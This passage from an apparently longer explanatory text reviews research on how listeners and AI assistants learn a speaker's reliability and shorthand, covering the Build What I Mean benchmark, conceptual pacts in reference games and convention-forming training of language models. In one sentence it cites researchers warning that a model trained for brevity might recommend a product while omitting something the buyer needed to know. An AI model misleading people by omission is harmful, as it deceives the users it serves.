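Not everyone adjusted. Mayn set aside 25 of the 97 people when fitting a model of learning, because they either switched between the objects in a way that suggested guessing or gave nearly the same response throughout. About half of the other 72 were best described as starting out moderately inclined to trust a partner and beginning afresh with the second one. The rest differed in how much they trusted people at first and how much their experience with one partner affected their trust in the next. The model predicted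 76 per cent of responses exactly with separate settings for each person, compared with 72 per cent with the same settings for everyone.

The second study used the block-building game, which is closer to ordinary instructions. Eighty people followed written instructions that they believed came from two earlier participants. The usual inference, that a missing colour or height matched the previous step, was always right for one speaker but wrong in eight of the other's 12 incomplete instructions. (In a pilot it had been wrong every time, and some people decided that the speaker was being uncooperative rather than careless.)

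People again became more confident with the first speaker and less with the second, but only when an instruction left something out. They seldom abandoned the usual inference. Only about 6 per cent of the structures they built from incomplete instructions contained a deliberate guess at some other colour or height, though 57 of the 80 people guessed at least once. There were many other colours to choose from, so a guess was unlikely to be right. Distrust also carried over more in this game. People who met the unreliable speaker first were less confident with the reliable one afterwards.

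Participants could also type a question, although they knew that nobody would answer it. Half of them (40 people) did so at least once. They asked an average of 7.4 questions about the unreliable speaker's 12 incomplete instructions and 5.5 about the other speaker's.

### Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa

Bila and colleagues used the same instructions to test language models in a benchmark called Build What I Mean. They named the reliable speaker Pragmatic Pia and the other Literal Lisa. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. The usual inference is right for all 12 of Pia's incomplete instructions but only four of Lisa's. After every instruction, the model is told what the speaker wanted.

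The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, after rejecting three other models. DeepSeek-R1 made too many mistakes with complete instructions, while Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1 gave top confidence ratings to everything. The three tested models were therefore a favourable selection, since they had already shown some sensitivity to missing information.

In the first experiment, each model did 30 sessions and rated its confidence from 1 to 4 after every structure. When the instructions were complete, all three models were right more than 95 per cent of the time and nearly always confident, whoever was speaking. When Pia's instructions were incomplete, the models made the usual inference without any examples: GPT in 98 per cent of cases, Claude in 92 and Gemini in 89. When experience with Lisa suggested that this inference would probably fail, GPT still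 made it 79 per cent of the time and Gemini 70, while Claude made it as often as before.

In the second experiment, the models played for points and no longer rated their confidence. They gained 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one. For each instruction, a model could give up 5 points to ask one question, and the answer was always correct.

These numbers determine when it pays to ask. If the builder thinks its guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing is worth $10p - 10(1 - p)$, or $20p - 10$ points on average. Asking and then building correctly is worth 5. So guessing pays only when $p$ is above 0.75. (Other costs would give another threshold, and the general rule for asking has to allow for that.)

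A builder that has learned to trust Pia should never ask her about an omission, while one that has learned not to trust Lisa should ask her about every omission. The estimates in the earlier example lead to this behavior fairly quickly. A builder guesses if it starts by giving the default reading a probability of 0.83, but one failure lowers that to 0.48, and it then asks. A more suspicious builder, which starts with even odds that the speaker is reliable, gives the default reading a probability of 0.64 and asks the first time. If Pia's answer confirms that reading, the probability rises to 0.79, and the builder can start guessing after that one question.

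In the table of the models' results, the confidence ratings are for incomplete instructions and come from the regression in the first experiment. The other results come from the second experiment, and the points are calculated from accuracy and the number of questions.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence with Pia | 3.36 | 2.92 | 3.35 |
| Confidence with Lisa | 2.75 | 2.62 | 3.25 |
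| Questions to Pia | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Questions to Lisa | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Correct structures | 73% | 86% | 89% |
| Points per session | 184 | 166 | 225 |

GPT-5.1 distinguished between the speakers most clearly, with its confidence dropping by 0.6 points, but it hardly ever asked a question, even of Lisa. Gemini's confidence dropped by about 0.3 points, and it asked both speakers about almost everything they left out. Claude's confidence dropped by only 0.1 points, and it asked Lisa one more question than Pia.

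Gemini built more correct structures than GPT but earned fewer points, because it lost about 59 points a session by asking Pia questions it didn't need to ask. It built 14 per cent of its structures wrongly even though it asked about nearly every omission, so most of those errors must have come from the building itself.

For comparison, a builder that made no mistakes of that kind and knew both speakers from the start would score 340. One that asked about every omission would score 280, and one that always made the usual inference would score 240. A builder that trusted each speaker until the first failure, and then asked about every omission, would average about 327 if Lisa's instructions came in random order. All of the models scored below 240.

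The question counts rest on very little data. The published totals imply that each model played only four sessions, in which Claude asked Lisa 38 questions and Pia 34, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was clearer among the 40 people who asked questions, who asked the unreliable speaker about a third more. But they got no answers and lost nothing by asking except the effort of typing, so their questions show that they had doubts, but not that they would have judged sensibly when a question was worth asking.

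People's confidence also differed more between the two speakers than any model's did. GPT came closest to the human pattern. When Gemini was shown Lisa first, its distrust of her carried over strongly to Pia, more than was typical of people.

### Noticing without acting

GPT's confidence fell the most, yet it was the one model that never asked Lisa anything, possibly because its confidence didn't fall far enough. Lisa's omissions followed the usual pattern only a third of the time, but GPT's average rating was still 2.75 out of 4. A model can treat one speaker as less reliable than another without estimating that its own guess has less than a 75 per cent chance of being right. A rating of "3" also doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so a model would have to convert its rating into one before comparing it with the cost of a question.

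Alternatively, the models may have formed no such estimate while playing for points. The researchers asked them for a rating after every structure in separate sessions, but not during the points game. The models in the BASIS benchmark similarly inferred more about users' beliefs than they used, until a prompt told them to use what they had inferred.

The models' own comments suggest another reason. At the end of the first experiment, Bila and colleagues asked them to compare the two speakers. All three said that Pia's instructions were easier to follow, but they explained this by saying that Lisa left out more. In fact both left out the same amount, and the difference was in whether the usual inference worked. A model that has drawn the wrong lesson will see an omission by Pia as the same kind of problem as an omission by Lisa, and will have no reason to treat it differently. This would explain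 Gemini's questions quite well, but it doesn't explain why GPT asked none. (Such comments may also be a poor guide to how a model made its choices.)

The penalty for asking clearly had some influence. In a pilot with no penalty, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. When each question lost them 5 points, GPT seems to have treated asking as never worthwhile, and Gemini as nearly always worthwhile. Either policy could be reasonable with an unknown speaker, but neither makes any use of 20 rounds of experience.

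Other studies have found that models sometimes ask for help too rarely and sometimes too often. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but almost always answered them when given only the question. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous cases. Giving models background documents made them ask even less. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that models asked for help even when doing so was certain to lower their scores.

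A prompt may be able to connect the judgement to the action. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that makes an agent score its uncertainty about the request before it acts, separately from its confidence in the action. A score of 0 means the request leaves nothing open, and 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state. The scores stay in the agent's history, so it can consult them later.

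This would at least make a model like GPT-5.1 consider what Lisa had left out. But the scale measures how much is missing from the request, and "stack two blocks" lacks a colour whoever says it. To treat Pia and Lisa differently, the agent would also need a record of how often it had guessed correctly for each of them.

People's stated opinion of a speaker can differ from how they treat its messages. In 2023, Mayn had 40 people play a reference game with messages they believed were from ChatGPT. They gave the careful reading an average of 60 points out of 100, compared with 71 when they believed an adult had sent the messages. Afterwards, nearly all of them said they were confident that ChatGPT could do the reasoning needed to choose a message well. Mayn suggests that they doubted its willingness to cooperate rather than its ability. They may also have thought less hard about messages from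 a machine.

Build What I Mean makes learning about a speaker unusually easy because the instructions are short, the same inference applies to all of them, and the builder always finds out what the speaker wanted. A real user may not notice for days that an assistant ran the wrong tests, or may run the right ones without telling the assistant.

An assistant that treats every silence as a success will become too trusting. Suppose users complain about only half of its wrong guesses, and it starts with a 0.5 probability that a user is reliable. Five instructions without a complaint should raise that probability to 0.87, but counting them as five successes would raise it to 0.99.

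## Learning one speaker's words and shorthand

An assistant may know how much a user understands, and how far to trust what they leave out, but still not know what they mean by "ship it". One developer might mean putting a change on staging, while another might mean putting it live in production. A dictionary won't show which one a user means, so the assistant has to learn the phrase from the person who uses it, as colleagues learn each other's nicknames and abbreviations.

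### From 54 words to four

Psychologists study this kind of learning with the repeated reference game, in which two people refer to the same few things again and again. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's version, a director and a matcher sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing tangrams, odd silhouettes without ordinary names. The director had to get the matcher to lay out the cards in a particular order just by talking. They did this six times, with a new order each time.

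Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark quote what one pair said about a single figure. In the first round, the director said it "resembles someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs" and described its two feet. The matcher mentioned a diamond on the right, and they agreed on where it was. This took 54 words and six turns. By the third round, the director was saying "the person climbing the stairs", and the exchange took 11 words. In the sixth round, the director said "Um, stair climber" and the matcher said "Okay", which took four words in total.

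"Stair climber" might have puzzled the matcher at the start, since several figures look a bit like people. The matcher understood it in the sixth round because the pair had already agreed which figure looked like someone on stairs.

In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment on changing partners, with 32 groups, the average time per round with the first partner fell from 340 seconds to 49. Some directors then had to start again with someone who had heard none of the conversation. The number of words they used per figure rose from about eight to 30, and their first round with the new partner took 196 seconds. That was still faster than their first round with the original partner, which took 304 seconds, so part of the earlier gain came from the director's own practice.

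Other newcomers had sat in the room and heard everything but had not seen the figures, so they had not learned which figure each short name referred to. They were no easier to work with than complete strangers, and directors used even more words with them, about 46 per figure.

### Pacts between two people

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this kind of agreement a conceptual pact. Two people agree, for the time being, to see something in a certain way and refer to it accordingly. This convention may hold only between the two of them.

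*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment from Brennan and Clark's 1996 study. People first called an object "the shoe" because it was the only shoe in sight. When the researchers put it among other shoes, people switched to "the pennyloafer". After the other shoes were removed, many people kept saying "the pennyloafer", although "the shoe" would have worked again.

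A newcomer who heard "the pennyloafer" might reasonably look around for a second shoe, but the speaker's partner knows it is just their name for the shoe. The newcomer would be reasoning like listeners who expect a short cup when somebody says "the tall cup".

Pacts also affect what a listener expects from a particular person. In a 2003 experiment by Charles Metzing and Brennan, people settled on a name for an object with one partner. Later, either that partner or a newcomer used a different name that fitted just as well. Listeners were slower to find the object when the new name came from the old partner. They may have wondered why the old partner didn't use the agreed name, a question that didn't arise with the newcomer, who had never agreed on one.

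In a rival account, Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod explain much of this coordination by priming, which requires no agreement between speakers. Hearing or saying a word makes it easier to retrieve, so two people who talk for a while end up using the same words without having to keep track of what the other person knows.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that priming happens, but doubt that it explains why descriptions get shorter. If people just repeated what they had heard, they would presumably repeat the long description. Speakers also shorten their descriptions when the listener isn't allowed to speak and the only feedback is whether the listener chose correctly. If that feedback shows that the listener keeps making mistakes, the descriptions stay long. When Michel Hupet and Yves Chantraine had people repeatedly describe the same things for somebody who would read the descriptions later,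 the descriptions got no shorter, and some got longer.

Priming also doesn't easily explain the effect of changing partners, because the short names were still just as fresh in the director's mind when the newcomer sat down. It may well help to explain which words survive, but people still seem to need some sign that the other person has understood before they shorten anything. Hawkins and colleagues regard the two accounts as compatible, and the evidence supports that.

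### Why people start with too many words

The RSA calculations for the developer assumed that both sides knew what each word meant. Hawkins and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, each partner $k$ has a lexicon $\phi_k$, which is a list of what words mean to that person. Lexicons differ, but they resemble each other because they all come from one community, whose general habits the model represents by $\Theta$. After some exchanges with a partner, which make up the data $D_k$, the listener updates both beliefs together:

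$$P(\phi_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \propto P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\, P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\, P(\Theta)$$

$P(\Theta)$ is what the listener already believed about how people in general use words. $P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)$ is how likely a member of such a community is to have this lexicon, and $P(D_k \mid \phi_k)$ is how well the lexicon explains what the partner has said and done. The model uses RSA for this last term, so it assumes that the partner chooses words sensibly. If a partner calls the square "dax", that is also some evidence that their other words don't mean "square".

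Uncertainty about what words mean to a listener is enough to make a speaker use more of them. Suppose a speaker wants a listener to pick a square rather than a circle, and thinks that each of two words has a 55 per cent chance of meaning "square" to this listener. Either word alone has a 45 per cent chance of meaning "circle". If the speaker says both, the chance that both mean "circle" is only 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20 per cent. About half the time, the two words contradict each other and the listener has to guess. In the model, misleading the listener is much worse than leaving them unsure, so the speaker starts by using both words.

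Now the listener picks the square. They are more likely to do so if both words mean "square" to them, so the speaker's confidence in each word rises from 0.55 to 0.78, then to 0.85 after a second success. By then the extra word adds little information but takes as much effort as before, so the speaker drops it. In the simulations, messages averaged about one and a half words at first and about one by the end.

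The model also gives older exchanges less weight, so an early misunderstanding doesn't cause lasting problems. In most of the simulations, each exchange counted 80 per cent as much as the one after it. At that rate, an exchange ten before the latest counts about a tenth as much.

### What Ana's "ship it" says about Ben's

When the assistant meets a second developer, it has to decide how much of what it learned from the first still applies. There are broadly three ways to do this:

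- With no pooling, the assistant keeps a separate record for each person and learns nothing from one about another.
- With complete pooling, it keeps a single record and adds everyone's usage to it.
- With partial pooling, which is Hawkins and colleagues' proposal, it keeps separate beliefs about each person but uses them to revise its view of the community, and that view is its starting point with anyone new.

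Suppose Ana says "ship it" four times and turns out to mean staging each time. Then Ben joins, and when he says it, he means production. Assume for simplicity that each person has one usual meaning and uses it nine times in ten. Before meeting anyone, the assistant treats every possible share of developers who usually mean staging as equally likely. The table shows the probability it assigns to a given person usually meaning staging.

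| What has happened | Whose "ship it" | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has meant staging four times | Ben's | 0.50 | over 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Ben has then meant production twice | Ben's | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Ben has meant production six times | Ana's | over 0.99 | 0.01 | over 0.99 |
| Ben has meant production six times | A new user's | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

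With complete pooling, the assistant misinterprets both developers. At first it still expects Ben to mean staging after he has twice meant production. Later, because Ben has used "ship it" more often than Ana, it concludes that she means production too, and the next time she says it, her unfinished work may go out to customers.

With partial pooling, Ana's habit gives the assistant a weak expectation about Ben, which two corrections are enough to overturn. Forty more examples from Ana would leave the probability that Ben means staging at 0.67, because they would all be evidence about one person. Agreement between different people would raise it more. If two developers meant staging, the probability that the next one does too would be 0.75, and if eight did, it would be 0.90.

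The less the assistant expects people to differ, the stronger the hunch should be. If it initially believed that developers in a team nearly always agree on their jargon, Ana's example alone could raise the figure for Ben from 0.67 to about 0.92. The assistant could also expect more agreement on some words than on others, just as a doctor can be surer that a new patient knows what "dog" means than "sclerotic aorta".

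### Networks of four

Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations*, tested these predictions with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played the tangram game by text chat with each of the other three in turn. Each pair referred to each of four figures four times before switching partners. A coloured avatar reminded people who they were talking to.

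Partial pooling predicts that descriptions will shrink as people repeat them to the same partner, lengthen again when the partner changes, and start out shorter with each new partner than with the last. All three happened, although a model with no pooling doesn't predict the shorter starts and one with complete pooling doesn't predict the lengthening. Taken at face value, the regression results mean that descriptions got about 17 per cent shorter with each repetition and about 50 per cent longer at a change of partner, while opening descriptions got about 18 per cent shorter with each successive partner. Accuracy followed the same pattern, though its drop at partner changes was only just significant.

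Practice could explain some of this. People who have described the same four figures to two partners will probably have found neater descriptions by the third, just as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's directors were quicker with a second stranger than with the first. But practice alone wouldn't make people choose the same words as others they weren't playing with, and the wording of separate pairs did overlap more as the game went on.

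The groups also made it easier for a shared vocabulary to develop, because everyone played with everyone else. By the time a speaker met a third partner, that partner had already played two games with other members of the group. An assistant's next user may work for another company and may have had no contact with its earlier users.

### Adjusting a network to one person

The Bayesian model chooses among a handful of words and objects, but *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to ordinary English. In its example, a patient first asks a nurse for "the medicine for my back pain" in a small blue bottle in the bathroom, and a week later asks for the "back meds".

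They started with a neural network that had learned to caption photographs, and treated its general knowledge of English as the community lexicon. Fifty-seven people then played a game in which they described one of four very similar photographs, such as four pictures of cats, and the network had to pick the right one. After each choice, the program was given the correct answer and slightly adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It also learned from the noun phrases inside each description, because if "two men are sitting on a bench" meant a certain picture, "two men" probably would too.

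The network picked the right photograph 37 per cent of the time at first and 93 per cent by the sixth repetition, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the researchers ran the same messages through the network without adjusting it, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement didn't come from people learning how to talk to the network.

After the network adapted to one set of pictures, its accuracy on sets it had not seen fell by 10 per cent. The researchers reduced this drop to 2 per cent by penalising any change in how the network would caption unrelated photographs. The penalty does roughly what the community prior does in the Bayesian model, since it keeps what is learned about one person's usage from being applied to English in general. But Hawkins and colleagues point out that if the penalty is too strong, what the network learns from a picture will apply only to that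 picture. The patient would then have to explain "back meds" again when the bottle changed.

### Training models to form conventions

Large language models can adapt without any change to their weights, because the earlier conversation is part of their input. By default, though, they don't seem to use it to shorten their messages. Two projects in 2025 trained models to do this, one by having them imitate people and the other by rewarding short messages that worked.

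Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters first mentioned at length and later more briefly. About 11,000 training examples from these scripts taught the model to prefer the brief phrase for a later mention, and about 10,000 taught it to prefer the full phrase for a first mention. The model therefore also learned not to use shorthand with somebody who had never heard it. It had to produce a special marker before each repeated mention, which helped it distinguish repeated mentions from first ones.

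The test was a game unlike a television script. The model had to describe four everyday items, such as a dustpan, six times each without using their names. Untrained models' messages often got longer over the game. After training, Gemma-2-9B's messages shrank by 26 per cent, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 14 per cent, from 48 to 42. Accuracy rose as the messages shrank and ended close to that of the untrained models, which used far more words.

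By the end of the same game, people's messages were about 17 characters long. But this figure leaves out more than a third of the 200 participants, because they kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues think these people misread the instructions. That may be right, but some people evidently don't form conventions unprompted either. The listener in these games was also a model (GPT-4o-mini for the models' messages and GPT-4o for the people's), so the results don't show whether a person would have found the shorter messages easy to follow.

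Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tested their model with people. To train it, they had one copy of Gemma-3-12B describe pictures to another. On each turn the speaker produced four descriptions, and the listener guessed the picture from each. Training taught the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had worked over any that were longer or had failed. It never rewarded the model for saying less than in the previous round, but the messages still got shorter because short ones became more likely to work in later rounds.

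In games with human listeners, messages about photographs became 41 per cent shorter and success rose by about 15 per cent. For tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to the model than to models without this training. In one game with two similar pictures of kites, the model stopped mentioning kites because that didn't help tell the pictures apart.

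The reward had to include both success and brevity. A model trained only to succeed was right more often, but its messages grew by 7 per cent over the game. A model trained only to be brief did hardly better than chance with a simulated listener. Vaduguru and colleagues also warn that a model that learns to achieve its goal in as few words as possible might recommend a product and leave out something the buyer needed to know.

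In both projects, the model described and the listener could only choose. An assistant also has to understand what users say, which is perhaps more important, since users will mostly want it to understand their shorthand. Hua and colleagues cite an earlier finding that image-reading models understand a partner's shorthand nearly as well as people do in games with four photographs, but a harder game gave a much less encouraging result.

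### Eighty-nine pairs and twelve baskets

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, repeated Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment with pictures of baskets. (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which process images as well as text.) A director had to get a matcher to put 12 baskets in order, four times, with the order changed each time. They could write to each other as much as they liked. A person or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could play either role, and the people were not told which kind of partner they had.

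| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change per round | Words used | Words reused from the round before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 32 | 80% | +4 points | Fewest, and falling | Over half |
| Two models | 18 | 92% | −5 points | Three times as many, not falling | At least 60% |
| Model directs a person | 17 | 85% | −15 points | Twice as many, not reliably falling | Over half, then dropping sharply |
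| Person directs a model | 22 | Lowest | No reliable change | Most of all | Low |

Only the human pairs got reliably better. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which would mean nothing to an outsider. Human matchers usually replied "got it" or "done", while the model tended to repeat the whole description when it was the matcher.

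Reusing words is a sign of a pact only if the descriptions also get shorter. In the column for reused words, pairs of models score higher than pairs of people, but mostly because the director kept giving the same long description. When the model directed a person, it kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, which is roughly what Metzing and Brennan's partners did when they dropped an agreed name. People rated their human partners above 4 out of 5 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability, and the model below 3.

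Some of the model's failures had little to do with vocabulary. In later rounds it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would ruin accuracy even if the descriptions were good. Its reasoning was also switched off so that it would reply quickly. It had the text of all the earlier rounds but no longer had the pictures, much like the newcomers who had heard the director's first conversation without seeing the figures.

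Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, kept the earlier pictures in the model's input and ran 40 more games of five rounds each, all between two copies of the same model. This time accuracy stayed high throughout. They had also changed other things, so keeping the pictures may not fully explain the improvement, but the result shows that the earlier decline was not inevitable.

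The models still didn't shorten their messages much by themselves. When the prompt asked them to be informative but concise, GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs 710. When it told them to keep track of their descriptions and make them shorter each round, GPT-5.2 pairs used 63 per cent fewer words and GPT-5.5 pairs 76 per cent fewer. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 was using fewer than three words per basket and was right 97.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 92.5 per cent.

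A developer who wants a less wordy assistant can therefore say so in the prompt. But the result may not be shorthand in the sense that "stair climber" was. Two copies of one model are likely to see a basket the same way, so a short label may work without any agreement between them. Zeng, Li and colleagues report that in another 2026 study, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, mixed pairs of people and models did poorly even when the prompt told the model to keep its expressions short. A short label like "dark round basket" doesn't help a partner who can see three baskets that fit it.

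### Remembering between sessions

Each of these games took place within a single session. An assistant that keeps no record after a session ends is like a new partner each time, so its users have to go back from eight words to 30. Stored memory could remove the need for most of those extra words, depending on what the assistant stores.

A transcript that shows only that Ana said "ship it" and the assistant replied "Done" records the phrase without its meaning, like the conversation the newcomers overheard. A more useful record would include what Ana meant by "ship it" (putting the change on staging), when she last used it that way, which project she was working on, and whether she confirmed that meaning or merely didn't complain.

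The project matters because the meaning of shorthand depends on what else the project contains. Ana may have called something "the dashboard" for months because there was only one. Once a colleague adds a second, the old record still points to the first, which may not be the one she means. Brennan and Clark's speakers could see the extra shoes and switched to "the pennyloafer", but Ana may not know about the second dashboard.

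An assistant's memory creates common ground only if the user expects it to remember. Suppose Ana starts a new session and writes "put this on the staging server" instead of her usual "ship it". If she assumes the assistant has forgotten her shorthand, she is just spelling it out. If she knows it remembers, the new wording might mean she wants something slightly different. The assistant could show that it remembers by using her phrase and its meaning in a reply, such as "I'll ship it, so it goes to staging."

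The assistant shouldn't use the phrase with Ben, who may never have heard it or may take it to mean production and be alarmed. Some shorthand is also private, such as a code name for a client or a rude nickname for a manager, and using it with a colleague would reveal it.

Teams do share a lot of jargon, though, and it would be tiresome for every member to explain it separately. Hawkins and colleagues note that their model could have extra levels between the individual and the whole community, for groups such as a team or a profession. An assistant could then treat a phrase as Ana's until several of her colleagues had used it the same way, before expecting it from the next person in the team. It would expect the same usage much less strongly from someone at another company.

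This works only if the assistant can identify the speaker. If Ana and Ben share a login, their messages go into one record, and even a careful system will pool them completely, as in the table. After Ana's four uses and Ben's six, it will assign a 99 per cent probability to "ship it" meaning production, whichever of them is typing.

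## Choosing between a literal reading, an inferred one and a question

An assistant may have learned what Ana means by "ship it", how much she knows and how much to read into what she leaves out, and still be unsure what she wants this time. It can take her words literally, act on what it thinks she was hinting, or ask her. If it doesn't ask, it may see a hint where she gave none or miss one she did give.

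### Seeing a hint that isn't there

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare these mistakes for a robot that learns what a person wants by watching them. A literal person just pursues what they want, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching it. The literal robot still draws conclusions from the person's actions, but it doesn't assume those actions are meant to teach it anything.

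In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is always fine. If grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route equally often, but a teacher always crosses the grass to make the point. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement. The literal robot's probability that grass is allowed is then

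$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The pedagogic robot assigns a probability of zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass. If the person wasn't teaching, it is now certain on weak evidence. A literal robot watching a teacher makes a milder mistake, since it favors the right answer but remains unsure.

Milli and Dragan prove that something similar holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write $U(H, R)$ for that payoff, $H_0$ and $R_0$ for the literal person and robot, and $H_1$ and $R_1$ for the pedagogic ones. The proof needs two definitions:

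- A robot is a best response to a person if no other robot would get a higher payoff with that person. $R_0$ is a best response to $H_0$, and $R_1$ to $H_1$.
- A person makes an improving response to a robot if their new behaviour does at least as well with that robot as their old behaviour did. $H_1$ is an improving response to $R_0$. It doesn't have to be the best one, so the theorem allows for clumsy teachers.

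From lowest to highest, the payoffs then have a fixed order, though neighbours can be equal:

$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $R_0$ is a best response to $H_0$, so the pedagogic robot can't do better than the literal one with a literal person.
2. $H_1$ is an improving response to $R_0$, so with a literal robot the teacher does at least as well as the literal person.
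3. $R_1$ is a best response to $H_1$, so the literal robot can't do better than the pedagogic one with a teacher.

A literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice when the designer doesn't know whether the person will be teaching.

That conclusion needs some care, because a robot can't choose which person it observes. Suppose the robot must decide whether to take a short cut across the grass, which gains 3 points if grass is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't. The short cut is worth taking if the probability that grass is allowed is above a quarter. So both robots take it after seeing the person on the grass, but only the literal robot takes it after seeing the person on the pavement. The table gives the average payoffs.

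| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teacher | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The payoffs follow the theorem's order, and the lowest comes when the robot sees a hint that isn't there. But with a literal person, the pedagogic robot scores only 0.25 points less than the literal one. With a teacher, the literal robot scores 0.50 points less than the pedagogic one, so missing a hint loses more here than imagining one. The pedagogic robot therefore does better on average if more than one person in three is teaching.

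The theorem therefore supports the literal robot if the designer wants to limit the worst case. To choose based on average performance, the designer needs to know how often people teach and how much harm each mistake does in the task.

### A test with 60 people

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and stepping on each colour either was harmless or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. The robot had to work out the rules from a person's route. Some people earned money only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and then play a similar game, and that they would also earn the learner's points.

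The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were, as the theorem predicts. But with people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, which should have done better there. That difference wasn't significant, so the safe conclusion is that the literal robot did no worse with them.

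The pedagogic robot was again more accurate than the literal robot when simulated teachers behaved exactly as its model predicted, so the real teachers must have behaved differently. One reason is that 30 per cent of the people in the teaching group fitted the literal model better. When the simulation included that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still the more accurate of the two, so the mixture explains only part of the result with real teachers.

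Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a better model of people, one that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted the teachers' routes far better, but the robot was no better at working out the rules.

They also prove that a model can predict what people say more accurately and still be worse for inferring what they want. Their example, retold here with developers, has nine observations. Of the three developers who want only the staging file changed, two say "only the staging config" and one says "the config". Of the six who want both files changed, two say "the config" and four say "both configs". An accurate model has developers who want both files changed saying "the config" a third of the time. An inaccurate model differs only in having them say it two thirds of the time, which makes the nine requests a quarter as likely. When a listener with even priors hears "the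 config", the accurate model gives a probability of 1/2 that the developer wants both files changed, and the inaccurate one gives 2/3. The inaccurate model's inference is better here, because two of the three developers who said "the config" wanted both.

The problem in this example is the listener's prior, which assumes even odds when twice as many developers want both files changed as don't. The inaccurate model's error happens to cancel the error in the prior. With the correct prior, the accurate model also gives 2/3. So a listener who knows exactly how people talk can still misread them by being wrong about what they usually want.

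### Instructions as parts of a joint plan

Milli and Dragan's top-ranked pairing is a person who teaches and a robot that expects to learn from them, so reading intent correctly can help. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant called CLIPS to do this in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS assumes that a person giving an instruction first plans what they and the assistant should each do to reach the goal, then starts on their own part and puts a few of the important steps into words.

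CLIPS reasons backwards from this. For each possible goal, it calculates how likely someone with that goal would be to act and speak as this person did:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, words}) \propto P(\text{goal}) \cdot P(\text{actions} \mid \text{plan}) \cdot P(\text{words} \mid \text{plan})$$

A language model estimates the last factor, how likely somebody is to express the planned steps in those words. CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that remain possible. It doesn't count its own behaviour as evidence about the goal, because otherwise it might infer from not having moved yet that the person didn't need its help.

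If someone sets three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", CLIPS fetches three of each. In a puzzle where coloured keys open doors of the same colour, if a player asks for "the red key" when there are three, CLIPS picks the one that helps the player get where they are heading. If the player asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems the player might want.

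The table gives results for 30 of these key puzzles. The literal assistant satisfied the instruction in the quickest way. The people were 100 volunteers who judged what the player wanted and how to help.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of its help that was right | Share of the right help it gave | Length of plan, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
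| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 83% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal assistant | | 65% | 54% | 1.55 |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | 85% | |

In 25 household tasks, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the words alone and 0.25 from the actions alone.

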